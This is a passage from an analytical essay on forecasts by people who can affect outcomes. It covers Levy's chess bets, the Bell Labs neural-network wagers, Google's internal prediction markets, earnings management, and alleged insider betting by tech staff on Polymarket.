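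The deciding match took place at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto in August 1978. Levy sat in a soundproof glass booth and played Slate and Atkin's Chess 4.7, which ran on a large computer in Minneapolis. He had prepared what he called an anti-computer strategy. Programs of the time could search only a certain number of moves ahead, so Levy first checked each position for short tactical tricks of three, five or perhaps seven moves. If there were none, he made quiet moves whose purpose would appear only later, beyond the range of the program's search. Without a long-term plan, the program would weaken its position or move pieces away from where they would later be useful.

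He overdid this in the first game and nearly lost, but managed a draw. He won the next two. In one game he played White and chose an opening that gave him Black's setup in the Sicilian Defence, his favourite opening, with an extra move. He knew what kind of endgame he was aiming for, and it was too far ahead for the program to calculate.

With 2½ points from three games, Levy experimented with sharp, tactical chess in the fourth. Ginger_GM identifies the opening as the Latvian Gambit, a notoriously risky choice for Black, and puts the program's search depth at nine or ten half-moves. Levy lost that game, then returned to his earlier strategy and won the fifth, which gave him the six-game match by 3½ to 1½ with one game unplayed.

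That fourth game comes close to an experiment on Levy's influence, with the same opponent and the same program but a different choice of strategy. On the standard chess rating scale, a score can be converted into a gap between two players:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(share of points won ÷ share of points lost).

Levy won 70% of the points, which implies a rating gap of about 147. He thought he could have won the match by 3½ to ½ if he had taken no risks in the fourth game. That would have been 87.5% of the points, implying a gap of about 338. Five games are far too few to measure the gap precisely, and Levy put it at no less than 200. Still, one change of opening made a large difference to how strong the program looked. McCarthy's forecast was about what programs would be able to do, but the bet depended on what they could do against a master who had spent years studying their weaknesses.

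The fourth game could also have caused an argument over the resolution criteria. Levy recalls betting that there would be no program "that can beat him at chess" within ten years, and one had now beaten him in a game before the deadline. The abandoned second games in the earlier challenges suggest that everyone understood the bet to be about a match. McCarthy, Michie and Papert all paid graciously. According to Levy, Kozdrowicki did not pay. Levy gives no reason, but he had only a spoken agreement to rely on, and he collected £1,000 of the £1,250.

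### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy sent a letter with his cheque. As Levy remembers it, McCarthy said he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy. He was sorry that all the real progress had come from "brute force", meaning programs that examined huge numbers of positions with little understanding of them.

McCarthy believed that a program would beat Levy, and he also had a view about how one would come to do it. The bet tested only whether a program would win. If Levy had also lost the fifth and sixth games, he would have lost the match, and McCarthy would have won the bet even though his reasoning was wrong. Outsiders would probably have taken the win as support for McCarthy's ideas about machine intelligence.

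People who lose bets often say afterward that they meant something slightly different, so it is sensible to read McCarthy's letter with some caution. His explanation also makes his original forecast look worse, because the program that came close to a master's level used the brute force he disliked, and the approach he believed in had produced nothing as good. But McCarthy did identify a real weakness in the milestone, which gave programmers a reason to use whatever method won games and no reason to prefer the kind of program he wanted to see.

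### How the bet became a target

After Levy won, Dan McCracken, who wrote well-known books on programming, told him that he surely wouldn't make another such bet. Levy said he could beat the programs for another five years, and in 1979 they bet $1,000 on it. At the end of that period, Levy played Cray Blitz, which had won the world computer championship in 1983. He had trained seriously with Danny Kopec, another international master, and they had developed the anti-computer strategy into what Levy called the "do-nothing" strategy. He won 4–0, though one of the four wins may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault.

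By 1984 Levy didn't want to bet again. He didn't expect to lose soon, but he could see programs were making serious progress, particularly Ken Thompson's Belle. But he thought it unfair to take away the target programmers had spent years trying to hit, so he offered $1,000 to the first team to beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. The offer was to last for the rest of his life.

Offering a prize is much weaker evidence of what someone believes than making a bet, because the person offering it gains nothing if nobody wins and may even hope to pay. Levy's refusal to bet after 1984 is therefore better evidence that his view was changing than his offer of the prize, which would have made sense almost regardless of how likely he thought it was that someone would win.

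It also made the contest more attractive to programmers. Michie and Kozdrowicki had to risk their own money, while a team that challenged Levy for the prize could win $5,000 and risked only its time. The original bet had already given programmers a named opponent and a date, and Levy wrote about it often. A public bet against a milestone can become a self-defeating forecast when other people take it as a challenge, as they did when Levy said that no program would beat him.

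It is uncertain how much difference this made to the programs. Levy says that programmers had all been striving to beat him, but he isn't a neutral judge of his own importance, and they had many other reasons to improve their work. Levy gave them some of those reasons too. In 1973, in a hotel bar after a tournament in Atlanta, he suggested to Newborn and Ben Mittman that they organise a world championship for chess programs, and the first one took place in Stockholm the following year. From late 1977 to the middle of 1979 he made 11 trips to Texas to help Texas Instruments develop a chess program for a home computer. He then set up a business that developed perhaps a hundred more programs. So while he had £1,250 bet on chess programs failing, he was organising the tournaments that he thought did most to improve them and starting to earn a living from the field. For Levy, as for the chief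 executive with a $1,000 bet, the money was probably the smaller stake. He says that the publicity was very good for his career.

The prize seems to have had little effect on when Levy finally lost. No one seriously tried to win it until the team behind Chip Test, later renamed Deep Thought. Michie, who had bet on Levy's defeat 21 years earlier, arranged a match between Levy and the program in London at the end of 1989. Levy predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did. By then the program was much stronger than he had ever been. A team that cared only about the prize could have stopped improving its program sooner, so the programmers presumably wanted to do more than beat Levy.

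McCarthy expected a program to be able to beat Levy within ten years, but it took somewhere between 16 and 21. Levy could still beat the reigning champion program in 1984, when McCracken's five-year bet ended, but had no chance by 1989. The exact date when a program first became good enough to beat him is unknown, because he didn't play a serious challenger every year.

### The Bell Labs bets on neural networks

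In 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik made two bets about a method, neural networks, rather than a contest. Jackel headed the adaptive systems research group at Bell Labs, where Vapnik also worked. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, remembers the group as stimulating and competitive. Its members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who became two of the best-known researchers in neural networks.

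A neural network is a program made of layers of simple, connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. The usual way to train one is backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to calculate how much each connection contributed. In 1995 researchers knew that large networks sometimes worked well but had no good theory of why.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of backpropagation, shows the record of the two bets at the end of a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. In the first, Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large data sets. "Understand" meant having a theory that gave the conditions under which a network would perform well and bounds on its errors. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, with a clause that he would also win if he worked out the theory himself.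 In the second, Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind.

Vapnik was an obvious person to find the missing theory, because he had spent much of his career on the mathematics of how well a program's performance on its training examples carries over to new ones. A plain bet would have given him a reason to leave the problem alone, or to withhold an answer until 2001.

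Suppose each side staked one dinner. Suppose too that other researchers had a 30% chance of finding the theory by 2000, and that Vapnik had an independent 20% chance if he worked on it. If both found it, Vapnik gets the credit. His average winnings, in dinners, are:

| | Vapnik ignores the problem | Vapnik works on it | Effect of working on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bet | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
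| Bet with the clause | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.12 |

In the plain bet, Vapnik loses if anybody finds the theory, and working on it himself raises the chance of that from 30% to 44%, so he has a small incentive to do nothing. With the clause, he loses only if others find it and he doesn't, so working on it lowers his chance of losing from 30% to 24%. The clause would have been worth having even if neither man would have changed his work for a dinner, because Jackel no longer had to wonder whether Vapnik was holding something back.

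The clause also changes what Jackel's side of the bet implies. If the stakes were equal, Jackel needed to be at least 50% sure that someone other than Vapnik would find the theory. With the same 20% chance for Vapnik, other researchers would need a 62.5% chance, and the theory would then have a 70% chance of appearing. An observer who overlooked the clause would conclude only that Jackel thought a theory at least 50% likely. Jackel also ran the group in which Vapnik worked, so he would have lost the bet if he had successfully encouraged Vapnik to solve the problem.

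Vapnik and Michie both asked for terms that depended on their own success. But Michie could lose money on his side bet, so he had little reason to make it unless he meant to build a program. Vapnik's clause could only help him, so it would have been worth asking for even if he had no plans to work on the theory. It is therefore much weaker evidence of his intentions.

### Vapnik's rival method and the second bet

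Vapnik's influence on the second bet came from a competing invention, the support vector machine, of which he was the leading proponent. The method sorts data into categories and grew out of the same Bell Labs group. According to Guyon, the real invention happened when a colleague decided to implement one of Vapnik's algorithms. Hinton has described the method as turning the raw input into a very large set of fixed features, then learning a single layer of weights to find the boundary with the widest margin between the categories. Because the features are fixed, the method can't learn several layers of representation as a neural network can.

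Support vector machines were more reliable in the 1990s. Training one is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is only better than those near it, as training a neural network can. Hinton says that support vector machines also needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory. The better Vapnik's method became, the fewer people would have a reason to keep using neural networks, so he was betting partly on his own work. Of the four links between odds and outcome, selection fits best here. Vapnik surely didn't develop the method to win a bet. He worked on it because he believed in it, and the same belief led him to bet against neural networks.

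By the late 1990s Vapnik seemed to be winning. Hinton says that most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by then, although psychologists still used it, and so did businesses for tasks such as detecting credit card fraud. Vapnik might well have won the second bet if it had been about what most machine learning researchers used.

But in the second bet, Vapnik had said that nobody would use such networks, so a single user could make him lose. LeCun says in KDnuggets' *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014) that he and Vapnik had nearby offices in Jackel's department in the early 1990s. LeCun wasn't one of the two bettors, but he could make Vapnik lose just by continuing his own research on convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images. He couldn't have made Vapnik win by stopping, because other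 people would probably have gone on using neural networks.

LeCun did keep using neural networks, and *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (LeCun, 2007) gives results from before and after the 2005 deadline. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, ordinary neural networks had error rates of 1.53% to 1.60%, slightly worse than a support vector machine's 1.40%. Convolutional networks did better than both. When researchers added slightly distorted copies of the digits to the training data, a convolutional network from 2003 had an error rate of 0.60%, and the comparable support vector machine 0.80%. The difference was much larger on a set of cluttered stereo images, where the support vector machine got 43.3% wrong and the convolutional network 7.8%. LeCun was arguing for his own method and chose which tests to show, but Jackel needed only to show that someone was still using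 these networks.

LeCun wrote in the same 2007 slides, seven years after the first bet's deadline, that the standard procedure for training neural networks still had "no good theoretical guarantees." So Vapnik won the first bet and Jackel the second, and each man lost the bet he had proposed. Hinton says both were wrong.

Jackel expected a theory of neural networks to arrive, and Vapnik expected the networks, which lacked one, to die out. Hinton argues that the real obstacles were computers thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets hundreds of times too small, and badly chosen starting connection strengths, rather than a lack of theory. In chess, too, computing power had mattered more than McCarthy expected. AI researchers' inside knowledge may be mostly about ideas, but both outcomes depended in good part on how many calculations a machine could do.

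Vapnik was nevertheless right that the lack of a theory would drive researchers away. LeCun's *Yann Response* defends neural network research against the charge that it is "alchemy". He complains that this attitude led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked.

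## Employees who bet on their company's deadlines and managers who forecast their own earnings

Between April 2005 and September 2007, Google employees made more than 70,000 trades in an internal prediction market. Many of the questions were about whether the company would meet its own goals, and some of the traders worked on the projects concerned. These trades are much better evidence than a few bets between colleagues, which can't show whether people who affect an outcome usually misjudge it, or in which direction.

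In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay a fixed amount if something happens. If a ticket sells for 46 and pays 100, a buyer breaks even on average when the event has a 46% chance of happening. Outsiders usually read the price as the traders' combined forecast.

### Three companies' markets

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) describes how Google's markets worked. Each quarter the organisers opened about 25 to 30 questions, each with two to five possible answers. Everyone started with the same amount of play money and traded tickets with other employees. At the end of the quarter the play money became raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or $25 to $100 per active trader.

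The market mainly covered Google's quarterly objectives, each of which had to include a number or a date. Google advised its teams to choose objectives they would meet 65% of the time. The objectives were therefore targets, and employees used the market to forecast whether the company would hit them.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, compare Google with Ford and with Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes basic materials.

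| Company | Period | Questions | Traders | Main subjects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2005–2007 | 270 | 1,465 | company objectives, outside news, fun | raffle worth $10,000 a quarter |
| Ford | 2010 | 149 | 902 | weekly car sales, appeal of new features | raffle for $100 gift cards |
| Koch | 2008–2013 | 1,345 | 57 | the economy, commodity prices, politics | recognition for the best traders |

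### Optimism about what staff controlled

Google's traders were too optimistic. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that tickets on outcomes that were good for the company were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. The gap was larger for the 50 questions with a clear good answer and a clear bad one. Tickets on the good answer traded at an average of 46%, which was below the 65% rule of thumb, but they paid off only 20% of the time. (These averages weight every trade equally, so 20% is not the share of objectives that Google met.)

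The optimism was concentrated in outcomes employees could influence. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated that traders were 24 points too optimistic about whether projects would finish on time. The estimates were 9 points for product quality and 4 for customer demand, neither clearly different from zero. Google's traders were about 11 points too pessimistic about outside news that mattered to the company, such as a rival's plans. Koch's traders, who bet almost entirely on events outside the company, showed no general optimism. However, Koch had picked them for their expertise, so the subject matter may not explain the whole difference.

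Bad luck is unlikely to explain Google's results. The company's share price more than tripled during the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the traders were most optimistic.

There is also no sign that people who bet on a project then worked hard enough to make it succeed. If they had, tickets on success would have paid off more often than their prices implied, but they paid off less often. The prizes were too small to change much. By the incentive formula, even a project leader with an influence of 0.5 and $100 at stake on a deadline could gain at most $50 by helping rather than obstructing.

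Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, and they tended to bet on good outcomes. The estimated bias is almost as large for team members as for friends, but only the estimate for friends is precise enough to rule out zero. Neither group made or lost money consistently, so either their inside knowledge helped little or their optimism offset the benefit. Experienced engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic and earned more. They presumably understood the work nearly as well and had less reason to want a particular project to look good.

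Recent recruits were also more optimistic, especially about deadlines and demand. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that these recruits hadn't yet learned how much the company's deadlines were goals rather than forecasts.

Some employees may have bet on success to impress their managers, but part of the optimism seems to come from mood. Cowgill and colleagues found that the bias was about 4 points larger on the day after Google's shares rose by 2%, and that the effect soon disappeared. Employees trying to impress their managers would have no obvious reason to try harder after the share price rose.

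The bias fell from 21 points in 2005 to 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007, and the last two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Traders with more experience or better past results bet against the market's errors. Only about a third of each quarter's traders returned the next quarter, and those who had done well were more likely to return. Prices therefore improved partly because traders learned and partly because weaker forecasters left, so the average Google employee may have stayed more optimistic than the market.

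### How the markets compared with experts

Ford already employed experts to forecast the weekly sales of its models. For six models over 13 weeks, the market's mean squared error, which measures accuracy the same way as the Brier score, was 26% lower than the experts'. With only 78 forecasts to compare, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

Google had no formal forecasts to compare with the market's, but it had asked product managers to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, which implies a middle estimate. On questions about demand, the market's error was 27% lower than theirs. At Koch, the market's error was 8% to 9% lower than that of similar estimates.

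The evidence that employees' markets beat experts comes from forecasts of sales, demand and economic statistics, not deadlines. Google's traders made their largest errors about whether projects would finish on time. These results therefore don't show that a market among an AI company's staff would predict a release date better than the project's manager could.

Ford's other market, on new car features, did much worse. Employees bet on whether a feature would interest enough people in a focus group. Features with mixed support among staff had prices near 50% but almost never reached the threshold. Ford changed the format after about two weeks, so it's unclear whether its traders would have learned. Optimistic traders at Ford always had to buy tickets, so optimism can't be distinguished from a general preference for buying. In the summary of its final version, *Corporate Prediction Markets*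 (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) mentions an optimistic bias only at Google.

Other companies have run markets on deadlines. Gerhard Ortner reported on some at Siemens in 1998, and *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) lists one product group's schedule and number of bugs among the subjects employees bet on. The economist Robin Hanson was struck by how little interest companies showed in these markets, given how much they improved information about schedules. *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (Hanson, 2007) notes that people give completion dates that are too early, and that bosses like this in software managers because it seems to signal ability. An employee who hopes for promotion then has a much stronger incentive to sound optimistic than to be accurate for the sake of a raffle.

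### Managers who saw the odds

Google also showed the market prices on its internal home page. For six quarters in a row, the company had failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders had bet heavily that it would fail. At a company meeting, another executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Managers then changed their plans for the team and the kind of candidate they wanted, and they filled the post that quarter.

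If the odds caused the change, the forecast was self-defeating but useful, because the low price gave managers a reason to fix the problem. An outsider who scored the traders only on that last quarter might have called them too pessimistic, even if they had been right about the old plan.

This is a single case, and the managers might have changed course anyway after six failures. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether markets altered results by randomly choosing which objectives would have one. They calculated that Google had too few suitable objectives to detect any plausible effect, so the size of any effect remains unknown.

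Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies whose senior managers shut down or restricted a prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have already known about the problems and wanted to keep up morale, or they may not have wanted their performance measured so early. In either case, the forecasts that survive in such a company will be more optimistic than its employees are.

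### A model of traders who change the outcome

With larger prizes, traders might try to influence the outcome as well as forecast it. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) analyze a market in which every trader can raise or lower a project's chance of meeting its deadline.

Their traders start with different beliefs and receive private information, but agree on what any piece of information means. They are averse to risk, to a degree that doesn't depend on their wealth. Each can push the project towards success or failure, at a cost that rises ever more steeply the harder they push. If q is a trader's initial belief and π their final one, then

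log[π ÷ (1 − π)] = log[q ÷ (1 − q)] + evidence + sum of everyone's pushes.

Traders who bet on success help the project, and traders who bet on failure hinder it. It would be natural to expect the two to cancel out, but they usually don't. Each trader pushes until the cost of pushing slightly harder equals

(π − p) ÷ A,

where p is the market price and A is the trader's aversion to risk. People therefore push harder the further their belief is from the price.

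Suppose a market has two equally cautious traders, and the cost of a push rises with the square of its size. Each trader's push is then proportional to the gap between their own probability and the market price. The optimist thinks success is 50% likely, which is odds of 1 to 1, and the pessimist thinks it is 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. The market settles at the geometric mean of these odds, 1 to 3, which is a price of 25%. The optimist is 25 points from the price and the pessimist is 15 points from it, so the optimist pushes harder.

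| Optimist's belief | Pessimist's belief | Price | Gap for optimist | Gap for pessimist | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 25 points | 15 points | towards success |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 30 points | none |
| 90% | 50% | 75% | 15 points | 25 points | towards failure |

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this pattern holds generally for two equally cautious traders. The net push favours success when the price is below 50% and failure when it is above. This is because a given push changes a probability most near 50%, so the trader whose belief is closer to 50% gets a larger change from the same effort. The net push never carries the price past 50%.

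Suppose each point of the gap leads a trader to change the logarithm of the odds by 0.01. In the first row, the optimist adds 0.25 and the pessimist subtracts 0.15, for a net gain of 0.10. Without any pushing, the price would have been about 23%, so opening the market has raised it by two percentage points. Three quarters of the traders' combined effort cancels out.

The price in this model is still a sensible forecast, because it includes the effect of the pushes. But it is a forecast for a project that people are betting on, so a manager can't use it to learn how the project would have gone without the market. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that this result depends on their assumption about risk, and that with other attitudes to risk they would expect manipulation to bias the price.

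Some of the model's assumptions fit a real company badly. In the model, a trader gives up as much to help a project as to hinder it, but a real employee may be fired for sabotage and is paid to help. If hindering meant giving up more, the traders' net effect would shift towards success. The model also assumes that everyone who can affect the outcome trades, and that none of them has a salary or career at stake. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das later modelled markets in which some of the people who decide the outcome don't trade, which seems closer to a laboratory where only a few of the engineers bet.

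In a laboratory experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of prices when some traders were trying to mislead them. Managers who only suspected manipulation also made worse decisions, even when there was none. So an outsider who dismisses insiders' odds merely because the insiders have a motive to distort them can lose useful information.

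### Managers who forecast their own earnings

Company managers who publish earnings forecasts have much more at stake than Google's traders did, and more control over the result. Suppose a company with 100 million shares forecasts earnings of $2.00 a share but is heading for $1.96, which leaves it $4 million short. Its managers have to estimate how much customers owe but won't pay. Ignoring tax, lowering that estimate by $4 million would close the gap without bringing in any cash. They could also deliver some orders early or put off $4 million of advertising.

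Accounting researchers call this earnings management. Kasznik (1999) studied how it relates to the information companies choose to publish, in *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management*. Managers have told researchers that they would sacrifice a small or moderate amount of economic value to meet the earnings that analysts and investors expect. They were more reluctant to adjust the accounts, even within the rules. Those answers concern other people's expectations, but a manager who has published a forecast has helped create the expectation and also has a reputation for accuracy to protect.

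Managers can more easily meet their own earnings forecast when the company is already close to it. A few accounting decisions can close a four-cent gap, but probably not a 50-cent one. A company that hits its forecast to the cent year after year may be making small adjustments rather than forecasting well.

Managers can also use their forecasts to influence other people. According to Buell (1999), Ron Kasznik and David Aboody used data from 572 companies to study executives who were about to receive stock options, and found that some timed announcements such as earnings projections to make their options more valuable. An option lets its holder buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the award date. If a gloomy projection lowers the price from $50 to $45 just before the award and the shares then recover, each option is worth up to $5 more. The projection could be honest,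 because the executive gains from its timing.

Control over a business doesn't guarantee good forecasts. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years and gave the firms an incentive to be accurate. The forecasts were biased, and the firms were too sure of them. Smaller firms did worse. Like most AI milestones, sales are only partly under the forecaster's control, since they also depend on customers.

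### From companies in general to AI companies

The optimism about deadlines probably extends to AI companies, since it appeared among people betting on technical projects their own company controlled. A new recruit's odds on their own team's project deserve the largest discount. An experienced engineer on another team may be a better guide.

It is much less clear that AI researchers' optimism would fade in the same way. Google's questions all had answers within three months, so a regular trader could learn from dozens of results in a year. A researcher who forecasts a milestone five years away would wait that long for one result, and might work somewhere else by then. Google's questions were also easy to settle. Marissa Mayer, a senior executive there, insisted that objectives contain a number, so an employee could promise to launch Gmail in September but not to "make Gmail a success". Many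 predictions about AI are closer to the second goal, which is hard to settle.

An AI company's leaders are also more like managers who forecast earnings than like Google's traders, because their reputation and funding depend on meeting the dates they publish. If a model isn't ready by the promised month, the company can release a weaker version under the promised name, just as a manager can bring forward some sales to meet a forecast. This doesn't work for a milestone that someone else judges, such as the proof of a particular theorem.

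In Google's internal markets, well-informed colleagues could make money by betting against a team's optimism, which helped to correct the price. A chief executive's forecast at a conference has no such built-in correction. Staff could bet against it on public markets, but they might then be exploiting confidential information. Google avoided this by not running markets on the objectives that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI company that did the same would probably have to exclude its most important release dates.

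## AI company staff trading on model release dates

Staff at AI companies can bet on model release dates in public prediction markets, even if a cautious company would exclude those dates from its internal market. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over activity on public prediction markets. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the executive Fidji Simo told staff that the person had used confidential company information in connection with outside prediction markets, such as Polymarket. OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades, so the dismissal doesn't show whether the bets were about release dates or whether they won.

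Polymarket's users trade under pseudonyms from cryptocurrency accounts called wallets, and anyone can read the record of trades. These bets are easier to interpret than most bets by insiders, because a pseudonymous bet can't be meant to impress investors or recruits, and an ordinary engineer has almost no power to change a launch date. If such a person wins reliably, the most likely reason is private knowledge.

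### The wallets that Unusual Whales flagged

The same Wired report included an analysis of bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, using criteria that included the account's age, its trading history and how significant the investment was. The flagged bets concerned the release dates of products such as the video generator Sora, the language model GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

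In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 wallets with no trading history were used to bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $23,800 each. Few new traders would bet that much on one software launch, and it's hard to believe that 13 did so independently within two days. But one person could have opened several of the wallets, so the bets don't show that 13 employees were trading.

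Most of the other flags are based on much less evidence. If 60 wallets held 77 positions, at least 43 of the wallets had only one flagged position each. One bet is not enough to judge a bettor's accuracy. An uninformed gambler who buys a contract at 20 cents wins one time in five, and a gambler who wins once and leaves looks much like an employee who did the same.

*Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, by the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, relies more on betting results. The group considers users most likely to be insiders if they bet on few markets and few topics and win more than 75% of their long shots, defined as bets of more than $2,500 at 35 cents or less. This test is more reliable for someone who has made ten such bets than for someone who has made two, because an uninformed gambler has about a 12% chance of winning two bets at 35 cents.

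Copying is another source of false alarms. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found in *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* that high-volume traders and automated wallets follow likely insiders in military markets, so one leak can set off many well-timed bets. Copying explains the browser cluster less well, since professional traders usually have a long trading history and these wallets had none.

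Unusual Whales also has a commercial reason to find suspicious trades. It had recently launched a tool for spotting them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Race to Unmask Insider Bets in Prediction Markets Is Heating Up* (2026). Its figures may still be right, but readers also need to know how often new wallets make large bets on launches that then fail to happen, and the figures Wired published don't show this.

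The effect of that missing number can be large. Suppose the market gives a launch in the next two days a 10% chance, and a cluster of new wallets appears before 40% of launches. If similar clusters also appear in 4% of two-day periods without a launch, then after seeing one, an observer should put the chance of a launch at

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 53%.

If false clusters appear in only 0.4% of quiet periods, the answer is 92%. Counting the clusters that came before real launches doesn't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

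Flagging also tends to miss employees who lose their bets. An employee who bets that a team will meet its deadline, and loses because the team is late, looks like any other losing bettor. The success of flagged wallets on Polymarket is therefore compatible with the optimism about deadlines that Google's staff showed in their internal market.

### The bets before GPT-5.2

In early December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, The Information reported.

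This is weaker evidence of inside knowledge than the browser cluster. The winnings were a little over $3,000 per account, and the bettors only had to predict that the release would come before a deadline, which it did by two days. Someone who had heard a rumour, or had noticed how often OpenAI releases models, might have made the same bet. Nobody has publicly tied the accounts to OpenAI staff.

There are similar hints about other launches. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes an AI system that searched Polymarket's records and found accounts "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, at least one of which traded only on OpenAI events. Dubach also reports that about 85% of the trades flagged by another detection service, Polysights, were winners. How strongly this suggests inside knowledge depends on the prices the traders paid, since someone who buys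 only contracts priced at 85 cents on the dollar should win about 85% of the time without knowing anything special.

### The Google engineer's bets

The best-documented case involves Google's annual list of trending searches, "Year in Search", rather than an AI model. On 27 May 2026 American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he risked about $2.75 million through a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon and made about $1.2 million.

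Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* summarizes the allegations. Spagnuolo looked at the confidential search data around 15 October 2025 and began betting the next day. He looked again on 27 November and learned that the singer d4vd had overtaken the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person. About three hours later he bet on d4vd, whose market odds were close to zero. Google published the list on 4 December.

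Prosecutors allege that the Google staffer knew the results early, not that he changed them. They wrote that he "knew the outcome of these wagers before the trading public did" (OPB, *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026). Google said that he had used a tool available to all its employees (Grantham-Philips, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*, 2026). If so, thousands of people could have known the likely winner, but hardly any could have affected which name came first.

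The price of the d4vd bet gives little idea of how much the trader knew. BeInCrypto reported that the account turned $10,647 into nearly $200,000, which implies an average price of about 5 cents for a contract that pays $1. The market had put d4vd's chances at 0.2%, so the trader's own buying had probably pushed up the price. The average price shows only that the trader thought d4vd had at least a 5% chance. The trader had allegedly looked at the data three hours before betting, which suggests their own estimate was close to 100%.

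The change from Lamar to d4vd also matters for reading bets on release dates. In October the internal data could show only who was leading, because the public was still searching. A launch date on an internal calendar can also change. An employee who bets on it two months ahead is still forecasting, because a failed test or a rival's announcement may upset the plan, while one who bets two days ahead mostly knows the date already.

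The case was unresolved in early September 2026. Spagnuolo entered no plea at his first hearing, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*. His lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges. They argue mainly that American law doesn't cover the bets, and don't flatly deny that he profited from internal information, according to the Wired extract in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). If the court agrees to dismiss the charges, the case may end without a finding on what he knew.

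### Did the same account bet on Gemini?

AI company staff have probably traded on model release dates. Gizmodo's *Polymarket User Accused of $1 Million Insider Trade on Google Search Markets* reports that the user, AlphaRaccoon, had earlier made more than $150,000 by picking the exact day Google launched its Gemini 3.0 model. The odds were much less lopsided than in the user's bets on the Google search markets. BeInCrypto gives the same winnings but says the bet was on Gemini 3.0 Flash, a smaller and faster version.

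Gizmodo's account fits the dates better. Google launched Gemini 3.0 on 18 November 2025, but Flash didn't come out until 17 December, about two weeks after people began asking who AlphaRaccoon was. ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025) shows that traders were still betting on Flash's release date on 28 November.

The prosecutors' announcement concerns the search data and doesn't mention Gemini. Winning a bet on the launch day is consistent with access to Google's plans, and the later allegations make such access more plausible, but nobody has shown that the trader had seen a launch schedule. AlphaRaccoon would also have passed the usual check for new accounts, because its owner had opened it in May 2024, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026).

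### What a late bet reveals

A large bet from a new account shortly before a launch is evidence that the company has already decided to launch. It is very weak evidence of technical progress, because by then the company has built and tested the model, and the main thing outsiders don't know is the schedule.

Suppose observers think that a company's next model is equally likely to be a large advance or a small one. A well-timed cluster of bets then convinces them that it will come out this week. If the company was equally likely to release either kind of model this week, the news tells them nothing about which kind it is, and they should stay at 50%. But a large advance might need longer safety tests. If it had only a 20% chance of coming out this week, against 40% for a small advance, the chance that the model is a large advance falls to

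(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 33%.

Someone who took the bets as a sign of a breakthrough would have updated in the wrong direction.

Readers could learn more about the research from an early bet. If an employee bets in January that a model will be released by June, the result may depend on whether a training run works, and the employee may have seen how it is going. But the bet may also reflect the employee's optimism about their own project. Early bets also tie up money for months, so someone who only wants a quick profit has a reason to wait until the date is settled. Informed staff are therefore likely to bet when others can learn the least about the technology from their bets.

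A contract's wording limits what readers can learn from a bet, even if the trader was sure of winning. Under the terms in Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?*, the model had to be open to the general public, but an open beta or an open rolling waitlist was enough. The trader could therefore bet on the date without any view on how good Gemini 3.0 was.

### When a bettor could move the date

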